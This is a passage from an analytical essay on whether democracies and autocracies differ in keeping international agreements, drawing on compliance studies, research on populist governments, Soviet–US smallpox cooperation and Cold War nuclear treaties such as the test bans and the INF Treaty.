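| United States | 0.63 | +0.1% |
| India | 0.60 | +2.9% |
| North Korea | 0.52 | −4.6% |

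Norway had one of the higher commitment scores, but its emissions rose. North Korea's emissions fell fastest, but its economy was collapsing at the time, so its climate policy doesn't deserve the credit. China's emissions are also a poor measure of its good faith, because its economy was growing rapidly. Since emissions depend on so much besides policy, their weak link with democracy doesn't prove that democracies were insincere. The weak link does mean that the number of treaties a government ratifies is a poor guide to how much it reduces a risk.

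### When a good record means little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about easy treaties applies especially to comparing compliance rates between regimes. If an autocracy signs 20 undemanding treaties and keeps 19, its compliance rate is 95%. If a democracy keeps 19 of the same 20 treaties, and 48 of 60 demanding ones that the autocracy did not sign, its overall rate is 84%. The democracy looks less reliable, although it did just as well on the treaties they share and kept more than three times as many in total.

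The bias could also favour democracies. If a parliament blocks every treaty that the country might struggle to keep, the country will have a nearly perfect record of compliance with the treaties it joins. A dictator who doesn't need a parliament's approval may sign any treaty and end up with a worse record, even if the two countries would have behaved identically under the same obligation.

Studying a single rule solves part of the problem, because every government that accepts it has made the same promise. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts the article promises to let people and companies obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current bills. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. The IMF can deny its funds to violators, though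 it has seldom done so.

Simmons found that governments were more likely to accept the article, and to comply with it, when other countries in their region did. Governments with a reputation for the rule of law at home were also more likely to comply. She thinks governments comply mainly because investors and traders can take their business to a country whose government is more predictable. The rule of law overlaps with democracy but is not the same thing. Singapore, for example, has a strong reputation for protecting commercial contracts, although V-Dem does not class it as a democracy. An autocrat who wants foreign investment may therefore have good reason to keep monetary promises, but there is no comparable market pressure on governments to run their laboratories carefully.

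Even studying a single rule doesn't remove the selection problem. Governments may accept Article VIII because they already intend to keep their currency freely available, in which case their later compliance reflects that intention more than the promise. Researchers can measure and adjust for some reasons, such as economic conditions, but they can't measure a finance minister's private plans. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) re-examined Simmons's case with a statistical method meant to account for unmeasured reasons too, and the results cast doubt on how much the legal commitment itself had constrained governments.

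Simmons (1998) points out in *Compliance with International Agreements* that it is unclear what the denominator of a compliance rate should be. If a state could have cheated on a treaty every day for ten years and did so once, it could be counted as having complied thousands of times or as having broken the treaty. Datasets also include only the violations that somebody discovered, which could make secretive governments look more compliant than they are.

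### Which autocracies break their promises?

Autocracies range from committees of generals to single rulers whom nobody dares to contradict. If Weeks is right that some autocrats fear punishment at home and others don't, an average over all autocracies will hide that difference.

Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, compared different types of autocracy with democracies. One type is the "boss", a leader who dominates a regime built around a political party, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. Bosses were more likely than democracies to enter agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other types of autocracy differed from democracies slightly or not at all on either measure. Chyzh concludes that earlier studies may have found a democratic advantage because they grouped all autocracies together.

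Bosses sign agreements eagerly but comply poorly, so counting signatures on catastrophic risk agreements would make them look like the most cooperative governments in the world. Negotiators who deal with a boss should expect to reach agreement easily and should put their effort into verification.

Chyzh also found that governments of every type were more likely to sign agreements with a boss than with a democracy, but less likely to comply with them. The lower compliance looks like the first step of Dothan's contagion, in which states stop keeping promises to a partner they expect to cheat. But because this finding is about agreements with the boss, it doesn't show that democracies then began to cheat one another, which the rest of Dothan's argument requires.

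Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev write in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* that nobody has systematically investigated whether autocracies comply less. A survey experiment they designed may provide better evidence. In it, about 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, some democratic and some authoritarian, read about hypothetical treaties that differ in subject, the values they express, how they are enforced, and how well other democracies and autocracies comply. By comparing the answers, the researchers can estimate how much each feature changes officials' support for compliance.

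Their conference abstract describes what they expect to find but reports no results. They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with treaties on social and political reform. They expect a smaller gap for agreements that are technical, respect states' autonomy, or are already kept by most other autocracies. Treaties about pathogens or AI safety could count as technical, unless inspections make them look like a threat to sovereignty. Even clear results would have limits, because an official's preference about a hypothetical treaty may have little influence on a ruler's decision to break a real one.

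*Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg and Vikberg, 2025) supports the idea that technical subjects divide regimes less. It found that the mix of democracies and autocracies among an organization's members was related to its design in general-purpose organizations, but not in those with a specific task. Most agreements on catastrophic risks have a specific task. However, related work by Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) found that democracies and autocracies increasingly gathered in separate organizations between 1925 and 2010. That pattern would be a serious obstacle to any agreement that needs both the United States and China.

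### What averages miss about powerful states

Most of these studies weight every country equally, so Luxembourg affects the result as much as China does. That suits a question about governments in general, but agreements on nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI depend mainly on a handful of governments. A real difference between the average democracy and the average autocracy might not hold for most of them.

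The best estimate from Fairley and colleagues is also limited as evidence about China, because it compares each country with itself over time and so depends on countries whose level of democracy changed. China has been a closed autocracy for as long as the Communist Party has ruled it, so its history contributes very little. The estimate reflects how countries such as Portugal and Poland behaved before and after their transitions. We can't use it to predict how China would behave if it became a democracy, let alone how it will behave if it doesn't.

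A state's size also affects its incentives. Mansfield and colleagues found that countries with bigger economies were less likely to enter trade agreements, presumably because they depend less on foreign markets. Partners may also find large countries harder to punish. In Bättig and Bernauer's figures, China and the United States had nearly identical commitment scores, well below those of Germany and Britain. Although China was an autocracy and the United States a democracy, both had large economies and a lot of fossil fuel to give up.

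An average is most useful for predicting the behaviour of a government we know little else about. The United States, Russia and China have decades of conduct under specific treaties and inspections, and that record should usually outweigh a statistic drawn mostly from smaller countries and other subjects. The statistics can still suggest what to look for. Many observers think that power in China has moved from a collective party leadership towards Xi Jinping personally. If so, China now resembles the boss regimes in Chyzh's study more than it did twenty years ago, which is a reason to ask for stronger verification. It is a much weaker reason to expect China to break an agreement that its leaders need in order to survive.

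## What do populist governments do to international cooperation?

Populists lead both democracies and autocracies, so comparing the two kinds of government reveals little about them. They also pose a different problem from secretive dictators, since Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán attacked international bodies openly and won elections while doing so. The record of countries leaving international organizations reveals less about the damage than one might expect, and there is better evidence about governments that stay.

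### Why populists should be bad partners

Populists' hostility to elites extends easily to international organizations, whose staff are mostly unelected experts working far from the voters. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) write in *Global Governance under Populism* that populists of the left and right also resist limits on national sovereignty. Almost any serious agreement limits what a government may do, and many let an outside body judge whether it has complied. A leader who claims that he alone speaks for the people sees this as letting outsiders overrule them. Populists may also suspect that elites at home will take the gains from an agreement, and nationalist populists worry that foreigners will gain more.

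Populism could also disable a check that Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff described for trade agreements, in which complaints from abroad alert voters that their government has broken an agreement. This check works only if voters believe the complaints. A populist's supporters may dismiss them as the work of a foreign elite, or even count them in his favour. He may then lose little support at home for breaking an agreement, even though he faces real elections.

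Populism has few policies of its own. It sets the people against an elite but leaves open who the elite are, so leaders fill in the rest from socialism, nationalism or some other ideology. Chatham House's *International organizations must learn to live with populist challenges* (2023) gives the example of Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela. He rejected the World Bank and the IMF as creations of an elite, but eagerly backed regional organizations, especially those that brought together left-wing Latin American governments. A leader who dominates an organization can hardly portray it as a foreign threat, and his prestige comes to depend on its success.

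Having to govern can limit how far populists change policy. Alexis Tsipras won power in Greece in January 2015 by promising to end austerity, but by August he had accepted a third bailout that required more of it. The substance of India's foreign policy changed little under Narendra Modi, according to a study cited in *Populism and international relations*.

### Counting the exits

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas compiled a record of countries leaving international organizations and analysed it in a 2025 book. No common register of departures exists, so they searched news reports and supplemented them with archives and other sources. They counted only departures from formal organizations that are based on a treaty and have at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

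Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report 488 exits from international organizations since 1914 in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a summary of their results. Some were suspensions, in which an organization shut a member out. Countries withdrew 387 times between 1914 and 2022, which is three or four withdrawals a year across all countries and organizations, and the rate has not risen recently.

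Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between withdrawal from international organizations and either populism or nationalism. Governments were more likely to leave when they wanted different policies from the other members, or when they were losing power relative to them. The researchers see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move, which helps explain why governments losing power leave. They expect to have less influence later, so they have a reason to press their demands now. Some withdrawals had no connection with populism. Canada left three organizations in the early 2010s to save money. Britain, under a centre-right coalition, left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight other countries followed over the next five years.

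By some calculations, governments never carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which governs international mail. He won lower costs for the United States and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. About half of the countries that do leave an organization later return to it. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, under Ronald Reagan and again under Trump, and later administrations rejoined both times. (It has since given notice a third time.)

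Even if countries that leave international organizations often rejoin, they may return too late to help with a catastrophe. The United States' first absence from UNESCO lasted about twenty years, while a pandemic can do its damage within a year.

The lack of a link with populism could also be misleading, because withdrawals are so rare. If populists ran a tenth of the world's governments and withdrew at the average rate, they would make about 11 withdrawals in thirty years. If populism made withdrawal 50% more likely, they would make about 16, and chance could explain the extra five.

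Like a count of memberships, a count of exits doesn't measure how much each one matters. The American departure from the World Health Organization (WHO) came too late to be in the data, but it would have counted as one exit, the same as leaving the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Leaving the WHO is likely to have much greater consequences, partly because other countries are more likely to leave after a powerful one does, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found. Their definition also excludes arms treaties between two rivals, which are among the most important agreements on catastrophic risk.

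The exit data are therefore good evidence that populists don't usually withdraw, but they can't predict what a populist leading a great power will do. The Loop's *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism* argues that most right-wing populists in office avoid exits because leaving would make them look incompetent or irresponsible, but it treats Trump as the exception.

### Staying in and getting in the way

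A government that stays in an organization can still make it work badly. Pacciardi, Spandler and Söderbaum (2024), in *Beyond Exit*, distinguish four ways populists disengage: criticism, obstruction, extortion and exit. Obstruction means blocking an organization's work from inside, and extortion means threatening harm to get a concession, as Trump did with the postal union. They compared Orbán's government in Hungary since 2010 with Trump's first administration. Both often used criticism, obstruction and extortion, but rarely left. Pacciardi and colleagues think populists switch between these tactics because they have to look radical to their supporters while getting what they need from other governments.

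The United States showed how much obstruction can achieve when it stopped the World Trade Organization's appeals body from hearing cases by refusing to approve new judges. It remained a member throughout, so a count of exits would miss this. But the Biden administration, which was not populist, kept up the blockade. Examples from two populist governments can't show that populists obstruct more than others, because that would require comparing them with non-populist governments.

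Public hostility can also hide some cooperation. The Journal of Politics Blog's *How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations* describes research in which populist leaders attacked international organizations in public and dealt with them in private. An agreement that lets experts and officials work quietly may therefore survive a populist leader better than one that depends on summits.

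### Missing data

International bodies rely on their members for much of their information. The WHO can't coordinate the response to an outbreak unless governments report where the disease is spreading. Carnegie and colleagues argue that populists reduce the supply of scientific information, both by cutting budgets and dismissing experts for domestic reasons and by deliberately withholding some of the information they still have. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a left-wing populist, cut funding for Mexico's scientific institutes as part of a campaign against what he called a golden bureaucracy. Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing populist, removed scientists at Brazil's environmental agencies who were recording deforestation in the Amazon.

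To test the argument, the researchers took 252 health and environmental indicators from the World Bank's main collection of development data and calculated what share was missing for each country in each year from 1990 to 2018. They identified populists using an existing dataset, whose compilers used 770 academic works to classify 1,482 leaders. The dataset lists 51 presidents and prime ministers as populists.

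Carnegie and colleagues found that three or four more of the 252 indicators were missing when a populist was in power. A fall of about seven points on a 21-point scale of democracy would have a similar effect. Their estimate compares each country with itself over time and adjusts for income, democracy, IMF programmes, whether the leader was on the right, and worldwide changes in reporting. In the raw figures, populists had slightly less missing data than other leaders (54% compared with 59%), but many of them governed richer countries, which collect better statistics.

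Three or four indicators is not many, but the result is believable, mainly because of where the gaps appeared. Indicators that governments supply themselves were missing more often under populists, while indicators that outside bodies estimate showed no significant change. Non-scientific data, most of which are economic, also showed no significant change. A general decline in record-keeping would probably have affected the economic data too. The main result also held without the United States, and in both democracies and autocracies.

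The study may understate the problem because the World Bank fills many gaps later. In the first edition after a given year, 97% of that year's data are missing, but four years later only about 30% are. The Bank also filled more of the gaps that populists had left. An indicator that arrived four years late could therefore count as present, though nobody could have used it in an emergency. Most of these indicators are routine statistics, such as the number of hospital beds, so the study doesn't directly test whether populists hide outbreaks.

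To assess data quality, Carnegie and colleagues examined greenhouse gas emissions, which developed countries must report every year under the UN climate convention. They compared the reports with independent estimates from a European Commission research centre and a Dutch agency. The gap between the two was about 25% wider under populists, so a report that would normally differ from the estimate by 4% would differ by 5%. The errors did not consistently make emissions look lower, which suggests a loss of competence more than cheating. Cheating would also be difficult because independent reviewers check the reports.

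Reporting seems to recover within three years of a populist's departure. The evidence is weaker than for the decline, because a direct comparison of the two years before and after departure had only 33 observations and was not statistically significant. If the recovery is real, it gives some support to people such as Andrew Leigh, who hope to reduce catastrophic risk by weakening populism at home. International bodies could get quicker results by collecting more of the data themselves, which would shorten the time it takes to discover cheating under any kind of government.

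### Emissions and climate policy

Two studies test whether populism affects the environment, one by looking at emissions and the other at policy. *Populism and Environmental Performance* (Böhmelt, 2021) uses a database in which coders read four speeches from each leader's term and graded them from 0 (little or no populism) to 2 (extreme populism). The sample covers 66 countries and about 200 leaders between 1994 and 2016. Each extra point of populism was associated with roughly 13% more carbon dioxide emissions per person, after adjusting for income, population, democracy and other factors.

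Populism is unlikely to have caused the whole 13%. A new president inherits the country's power stations, factories and cars, and can't replace many of them in one term. The main analysis also doesn't compare each country with itself over time, so part of the 13% may reflect lasting differences between countries that elect populists and countries that don't. The link remained in Böhmelt's further checks, including one that accounted for past emissions.

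He also found that the link weakened in countries with closer ties to the rest of the world. On a globalization index from 0 to 100, which includes membership of international organizations and treaties, his estimates imply that the link disappeared at around 75 and reversed above about 85. This suggests that international commitments restrain populists who stay in them, although highly globalized countries may differ from others in ways he did not measure.

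A government can change its policies much faster than its emissions. *How do right-wing populist parties influence climate and renewable energy policies?* (Lockwood and Lockwood, 2022) examined 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 2007 to 2018. Experts in each country had rated its climate policy at home and in international negotiations, and the study converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 10. It measured right-wing populists' influence by whether they led the government, their share of the parties in the cabinet and their share of seats in the legislature.

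Full control by right-wing populists lowered the climate score by about 1.2 points compared with control by the non-populist right, a substantial drop given an average score of about 5. Full populist control had no significant effect on renewable energy policy, perhaps because nationalists favor depending less on imported fuel.

The effect on climate policy varied greatly with the electoral system. Under proportional representation, right-wing populists usually enter government as junior partners and care more about other issues, such as immigration. They held the environment ministry in only nine of the 43 European cabinets that included them, and five of those nine were in Poland. The study found no significant effect in countries with proportional representation, or in the European Union, where members share climate targets.

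In countries where elections usually produce a single winning party, populists can take over an established party and then the whole government. Lockwood and Lockwood estimate a 58% drop in the climate score for strongly majoritarian systems in which populists held the leadership and the entire cabinet. The United States under Trump is the most familiar case. Few countries in the sample met those conditions, so the exact figure is unreliable.

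The ratings may also be biased. They came from experts at universities, think tanks and campaigning organizations, many of whom probably disliked right-wing populists. If these experts rated their countries more harshly once populists took office, the study would exaggerate the damage. Constant harshness would matter little, because the study compares ratings over time.

### Weaker treaties

Populists can also stay in a treaty and negotiate weaker obligations. In *Right-wing populists and the politics of renegotiating international environmental agreements*, Huynh (2025) studied flexibility provisions, which democracies use to reduce their obligations to cut pollution. Right-wing populist parties win support by telling people who bear the costs of environmental rules that these agreements hurt ordinary citizens. Huynh argues that when such a party holds a legislative majority, it uses that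 position to get as much flexibility as possible from the other member countries. His statistical results support this argument.

In the terms Downs, Rocke and Barsoom introduced, negotiating an exemption reduces a treaty's depth but leaves participation and compliance unchanged. A government with an exemption can comply fully and pollute as before. Other members may still prefer this to losing the country altogether. The bargain makes most sense for a total-effort problem such as climate change, where a smaller contribution still helps. It would be much more dangerous in an agreement on laboratory safety, where one country's exemption could put all the others at risk.

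### Populism or ideology?

Right-wing populists tend to be nationalists and often favour fossil fuels, so the harm that some of these studies found may have little to do with populism. Huynh and the Lockwoods considered only populists on the right. The Lockwoods partly addressed this problem by comparing them with other right-wing parties, but populist parties are usually more nationalist than ordinary conservative ones. Their results also show that conventional ideology matters about as much as populism. Centrist governments scored about 1.1 points higher on climate policy than the non-populist right, nearly the same as the gap between the non-populist right and the populists.

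Böhmelt included left-wing populists and found no strong evidence that ideology changed populism's effect on emissions. An extra point of populism was associated with about 15% more emissions per person under right-wing leaders and about 6% more under left-wing ones. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the difference is real, so they don't rule out a much larger effect under right-wing leaders.

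Carnegie and colleagues have the best evidence that populism itself matters. They found that populists supplied less scientific data even after adjusting for right-wing ideology and, in a separate test, for nationalism. This finding also fits the theory better than the climate results do, because populists on both the left and right tend to be hostile to experts, whereas opposition to climate policy is mostly on the right.

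A populist who rejects one agreement may be a reasonable partner on another. A left-wing populist might accept emissions limits but let disease reporting deteriorate. A non-populist conservative might refuse the limits even while reporting everything accurately. Before ruling a government out, negotiators need to know what its supporters would lose under the agreement and whether anyone else can check the data.

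## How did hostile governments cooperate during the Cold War?

The Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox and signed nuclear agreements with the United States over almost thirty years, even though a single party ruled it without competitive elections, kept foreigners away from its factories and military sites, and taught that its rivals' political system would eventually collapse. Because the same state made these agreements under very different leaders, its record offers a rough test of whether to wait for political change or work with whoever is in power.

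### The Soviet proposal of 1958

In 1953 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, rejected the idea of eradicating smallpox, according to the Center for Global Development. The Soviet Union revived the idea five years later. The Soviets had sent no delegation to the assembly since the WHO's founding, and their return reflected Nikita Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010) describes how Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, began his appeal to the assembly in Minneapolis by quoting a letter from Thomas Jefferson to the discoverer of the vaccine.

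Zhdanov argued mainly that a worldwide campaign would be cheaper in the long run than vaccinating people in every country indefinitely. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but it still had hundreds of cases a year because the disease kept coming in from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. He proposed compulsory vaccination in the affected countries and expected to eradicate the disease within ten years. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive hot climates.

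The United States, the WHO's largest donor, was unenthusiastic. It was paying for a malaria campaign in which the Soviet Union had no role. Soviet leaders saw that campaign as a bid for influence in poor countries, and Manela regards their smallpox proposal as an attempt to seize the initiative. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, describe intense diplomatic negotiations over the plan. The assembly accepted the goal but provided almost no money for it. For several years a medical officer in Geneva and four field staff ran the programme on $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even so, the share of the world's population living in areas with smallpox fell from 59% to 31% between 1959 and 1966, according to Origins, a history magazine.

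The United States changed its position in 1965 and backed the campaign to eradicate smallpox. The malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had developed resistance to the insecticide DDT, and American epidemiologists had come to see smallpox as a better target. The Vietnam War was also damaging the country's reputation in the developing world, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show his belief in international cooperation. His officials told foreign audiences that the campaign rose above the Cold War, while arguing at home that disease bred communism. Both superpowers could therefore join the campaign while remaining rivals, and their rivalry was one reason they joined.

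### Vaccine, money and staff

The funded campaign, known as the Intensified Programme, won approval by only two votes. It began in 1967, when smallpox was killing about two million people a year.

The main Soviet contribution was smallpox vaccine. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, records more than 1.4 billion donated doses between 1958 and 1979, an average of over 60 million a year. Most went directly to countries such as India and Afghanistan. The United States donated more than 190 million doses, mainly to western and central Africa, where it also paid for almost everything except local salaries, petrol and vehicle repairs. Its recorded contributions from 1967 to 1979 were the largest of any country, at about $25 million, compared with $15.7 million from Sweden and $8.8 million from the Soviet Union.

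The Soviet figure is misleadingly low because donors valued their vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, while producing it in an industrialized country cost $30 to $40. At that cost, the 1.4 billion Soviet doses would have been worth $42 million to $56 million, although some of them arrived before 1967. International aid of all kinds came to $98 million. The countries that had smallpox spent $200 million of their own, according to a case study from Jones & Bartlett Learning, a textbook publisher, so they bore about two-thirds of the cost.

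The WHO provided about a third of the international money for the smallpox campaign, which it could spend wherever it was needed. Small sums for fuel and repairs allowed several African programmes to start. The WHO also gave the superpowers a place to work together. Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, headed its smallpox unit, which annoyed Soviet officials who thought a Russian should lead a campaign that Moscow had proposed. When Henderson asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, to continue the vaccine donations, Venediktov replied that his side had investigated Henderson and decided he was an honest scientist. Henderson credited the Soviet Union publicly for the campaign and raised problems with its vaccine in private. He also vetted Soviet candidates for jobs in the programme. Diplomats from both superpowers pressed health officials in countries where work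 was lagging, and laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the work of analysing samples.

Most other governments gave little, although eradication would benefit them all. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, Henderson warned that the money for its programme would run out in April or May. Democracies as well as dictatorships were free-riding. Judging by the American experience, this was also short-sighted. Every 26 days, the United States now saves as much as it contributed to eradication, because it no longer has to vaccinate people against smallpox or treat them for it.

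The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. An international commission certified the disease's eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly accepted the commission's conclusion in May 1980.

### Why smallpox needed little trust

*Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the superpowers' cooperation to the WHO's help, each side's interest in the result, and health experts' relative independence from politics. It probably mattered at least as much that neither side would end up worse off if the other quit. If the Soviet Union had stopped contributing in 1970, the campaign would have slowed, but vaccinated people would have stayed protected, and Americans would have been no worse off than if the campaign had never begun. By contrast, a state that destroys its missiles under a disarmament agreement while its rival secretly keeps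 some is worse off than before it signed.

The WHO could also check most of what mattered. A 1967 survey found that much of the vaccine in use did not meet international standards, so the WHO arranged for two reference laboratories to test it, whoever had donated it. Nearly everyone without immunity who caught smallpox developed symptoms, and there were no healthy carriers or animal hosts to spread the virus unnoticed. Before certifying a country free of smallpox, the WHO required at least two years of searching without finding a case, and it sent international teams to review the evidence.

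The two superpowers also did much of their work in different regions, so they didn't have to agree on daily operations. They cooperated even though each suspected the other of exploring similar research for biological weapons, as Sandakhchiev recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*.

Political will would not have been enough to eradicate a more difficult disease. The malaria campaign received much more American money than the smallpox campaign but failed because the parasite spreads through mosquitoes, which adapted. CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the smallpox campaign has succeeded.

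Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union, an authoritarian state, proposed the campaign that eradicated it and supplied most of the donated vaccine. This refutes the strongest version of the claim, that cooperation on such risks is impossible while authoritarian governments hold power. It is weaker evidence against the view that only shallow cooperation is possible, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons for wanting smallpox gone and gave up no military or political power to eradicate it. The nuclear agreements are a harder test of whether hostile governments can cooperate.

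### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Letters between the leaders could take many hours to encode, deliver and translate, so Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio.

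In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The "hotline" was a set of teleprinters, not a telephone, because written messages are harder to misunderstand. Neither side had to give up weapons or believe what the other sent. Both wanted to avoid a war that started through delay or confusion. They first used the link in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the United States explained why its aircraft were moving in the Mediterranean.

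The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, did limit what the parties could do. Negotiators had spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on how to check for underground ones. Distant seismometers could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev, who thought inspectors would be spies, offered no more than three.

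The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty by leaving out underground tests. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other states could detect from outside the testing country. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific. Because a state could expect to detect an atmospheric test within days, the treaty needed no inspectors and very little trust.

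The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was a compromise that still allowed underground tests. Both superpowers later carried out more tests underground than they had conducted in total before 1963, so the treaty did more for public health than for disarmament. In 1962 the two countries had tested at a record rate, mostly in the atmosphere, but they stopped atmospheric testing after the treaty. The treaty also survived Kennedy's assassination and Khrushchev's removal by his colleagues in 1964, whereas an earlier testing moratorium had collapsed within three years.

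The change of leader from Stalin to Khrushchev may have helped cooperation. Khrushchev had released many of Stalin's prisoners and loosened censorship a little, and Stalin probably wouldn't have sent Zhdanov to Minneapolis. But Soviet citizens still couldn't vote the government out, and if Washington had waited until they could, there would have been no test ban in 1963.

In 1972 Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon froze the number of long-range missile launchers and limited missile defences. These agreements also covered things that satellites could count.

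### Inspection under Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That November he and Ronald Reagan declared in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, this declaration helped prepare the way for later treaties. In October 1986 they met in Reykjavik and discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence system. Gorbachev had insisted on settling everything together, but in February 1987 he agreed to deal with medium-range missiles separately, and the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December.

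The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction, and could visit listed sites at short notice for thirteen years. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, because it made a long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one. Soviet inspectors had an equivalent post in Utah.

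Nuclear tests also became easier to check. A 1974 treaty had limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because some officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, but these travel better through the hard rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan than through the rock in Nevada. A magnitude 6 reading would mean well over 300 kilotons in Nevada but only about 120 in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test within the limit could look like a violation.

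In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure one of their nuclear explosions, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans favoured calculating an explosion's size from how fast its shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. Soviet scientists preferred seismic measurements, and the experiment let the two sides compare the methods. In 1990 the governments agreed on rules that used both, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force.

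The main agreements show how much changed:

| Agreement | Soviet leader | Main limit | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Khrushchev | None | None needed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Khrushchev | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Air samples and other instruments outside the testing country |
| Missile agreements, 1972 | Brezhnev | Frozen launcher numbers, few missile defences | Mainly satellites |
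| INF Treaty, 1987 | Gorbachev | No ground-launched missiles of medium range | Satellites and inspectors on site |

The first three rows support the common-ground strategy, since unreformed Soviet governments made useful agreements wherever they could without opening their territory. The last row supports the view that domestic politics matters, because Soviet leaders had resisted such inspections for four decades and none had agreed to destroy a whole class of modern missiles.

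### Economic strain, Reagan or Gorbachev?

A weak economy gave any Soviet leader a reason to want arms control, but it doesn't fully explain the terms Moscow accepted. Growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the armed forces consumed a far larger share of output than in the United States, and the price of oil, a major export, collapsed in 1986. But medium-range missiles were a small part of the military budget, and accepting foreign inspectors saved no money. Brezhnev and his next two successors had also led a failing economy, and they offered nothing similar.

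Reagan's admirers credit American pressure for the Soviet Union's eventual agreement to give up its medium-range missiles. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the medium-range missiles the United States planned to put in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Moscow refused, and when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later Gorbachev accepted an even broader ban. Without the American missiles, he might have had little reason to give up the Soviet ones. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, the Soviet Union had agreed to return to talks, so the pressure may already have been working.

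But the same pressure had led to a Soviet walkout under Yuri Andropov. Reagan had also become more conciliatory by 1984, which makes it harder to claim that toughness alone succeeded. His missile defence plan is especially hard to credit with the result, because it caused the failure at Reykjavik, and Gorbachev later signed the INF Treaty without limits on it.

Gorbachev's influence is clearest in the inspections and the unequal cuts. He was promoting openness at home, and he replaced a foreign minister who had held the post for 28 years. In May 1987 a West German teenager flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss the defence minister and other senior officers, which weakened those best placed to resist him. When the Soviet Union accepted sweeping inspections in principle, the United States scaled back its own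 proposals, partly because it didn't want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American plants.

The most plausible account combines the three explanations. Soviet economic trouble made a bargain attractive, Reagan's proposal supplied the terms, and Gorbachev was willing to accept them although his predecessors had not been. We can't tell from a single case how much each contributed. By 1987 the Soviet economy was worse than in 1983 and the American missiles were in place, so we can't be sure that Andropov would have refused the same deal if he had lived.

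Even if Gorbachev was decisive, this supports only part of the domestic-politics-first strategy. The Communist Party's leaders chose him, and foreign governments had no vote. The Soviet Union had a new leader with different ideas about security, but it was still an autocracy when it accepted the inspectors. Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty more than a year before the first contested national elections, which were held in March 1989. Outsiders who insisted on political change before negotiating would have had to wait 22 years after the test ban for Gorbachev, with no way of knowing that he would appear.

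Later events also weaken the link between democracy and deep nuclear agreements. In the 1990s Russia had a freer press and more competitive elections than at almost any other time in its history, but START II, a 1993 treaty requiring large cuts in long-range weapons, never entered into force. Russia's elected parliament delayed ratification for seven years and then attached conditions that the United States did not meet. By 2010 Russia was again much less free, yet that year it signed New START with the United States, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A reforming leader may have been necessary to break the taboo on inspections, but a much less liberal government could continue them.

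### How long the results lasted

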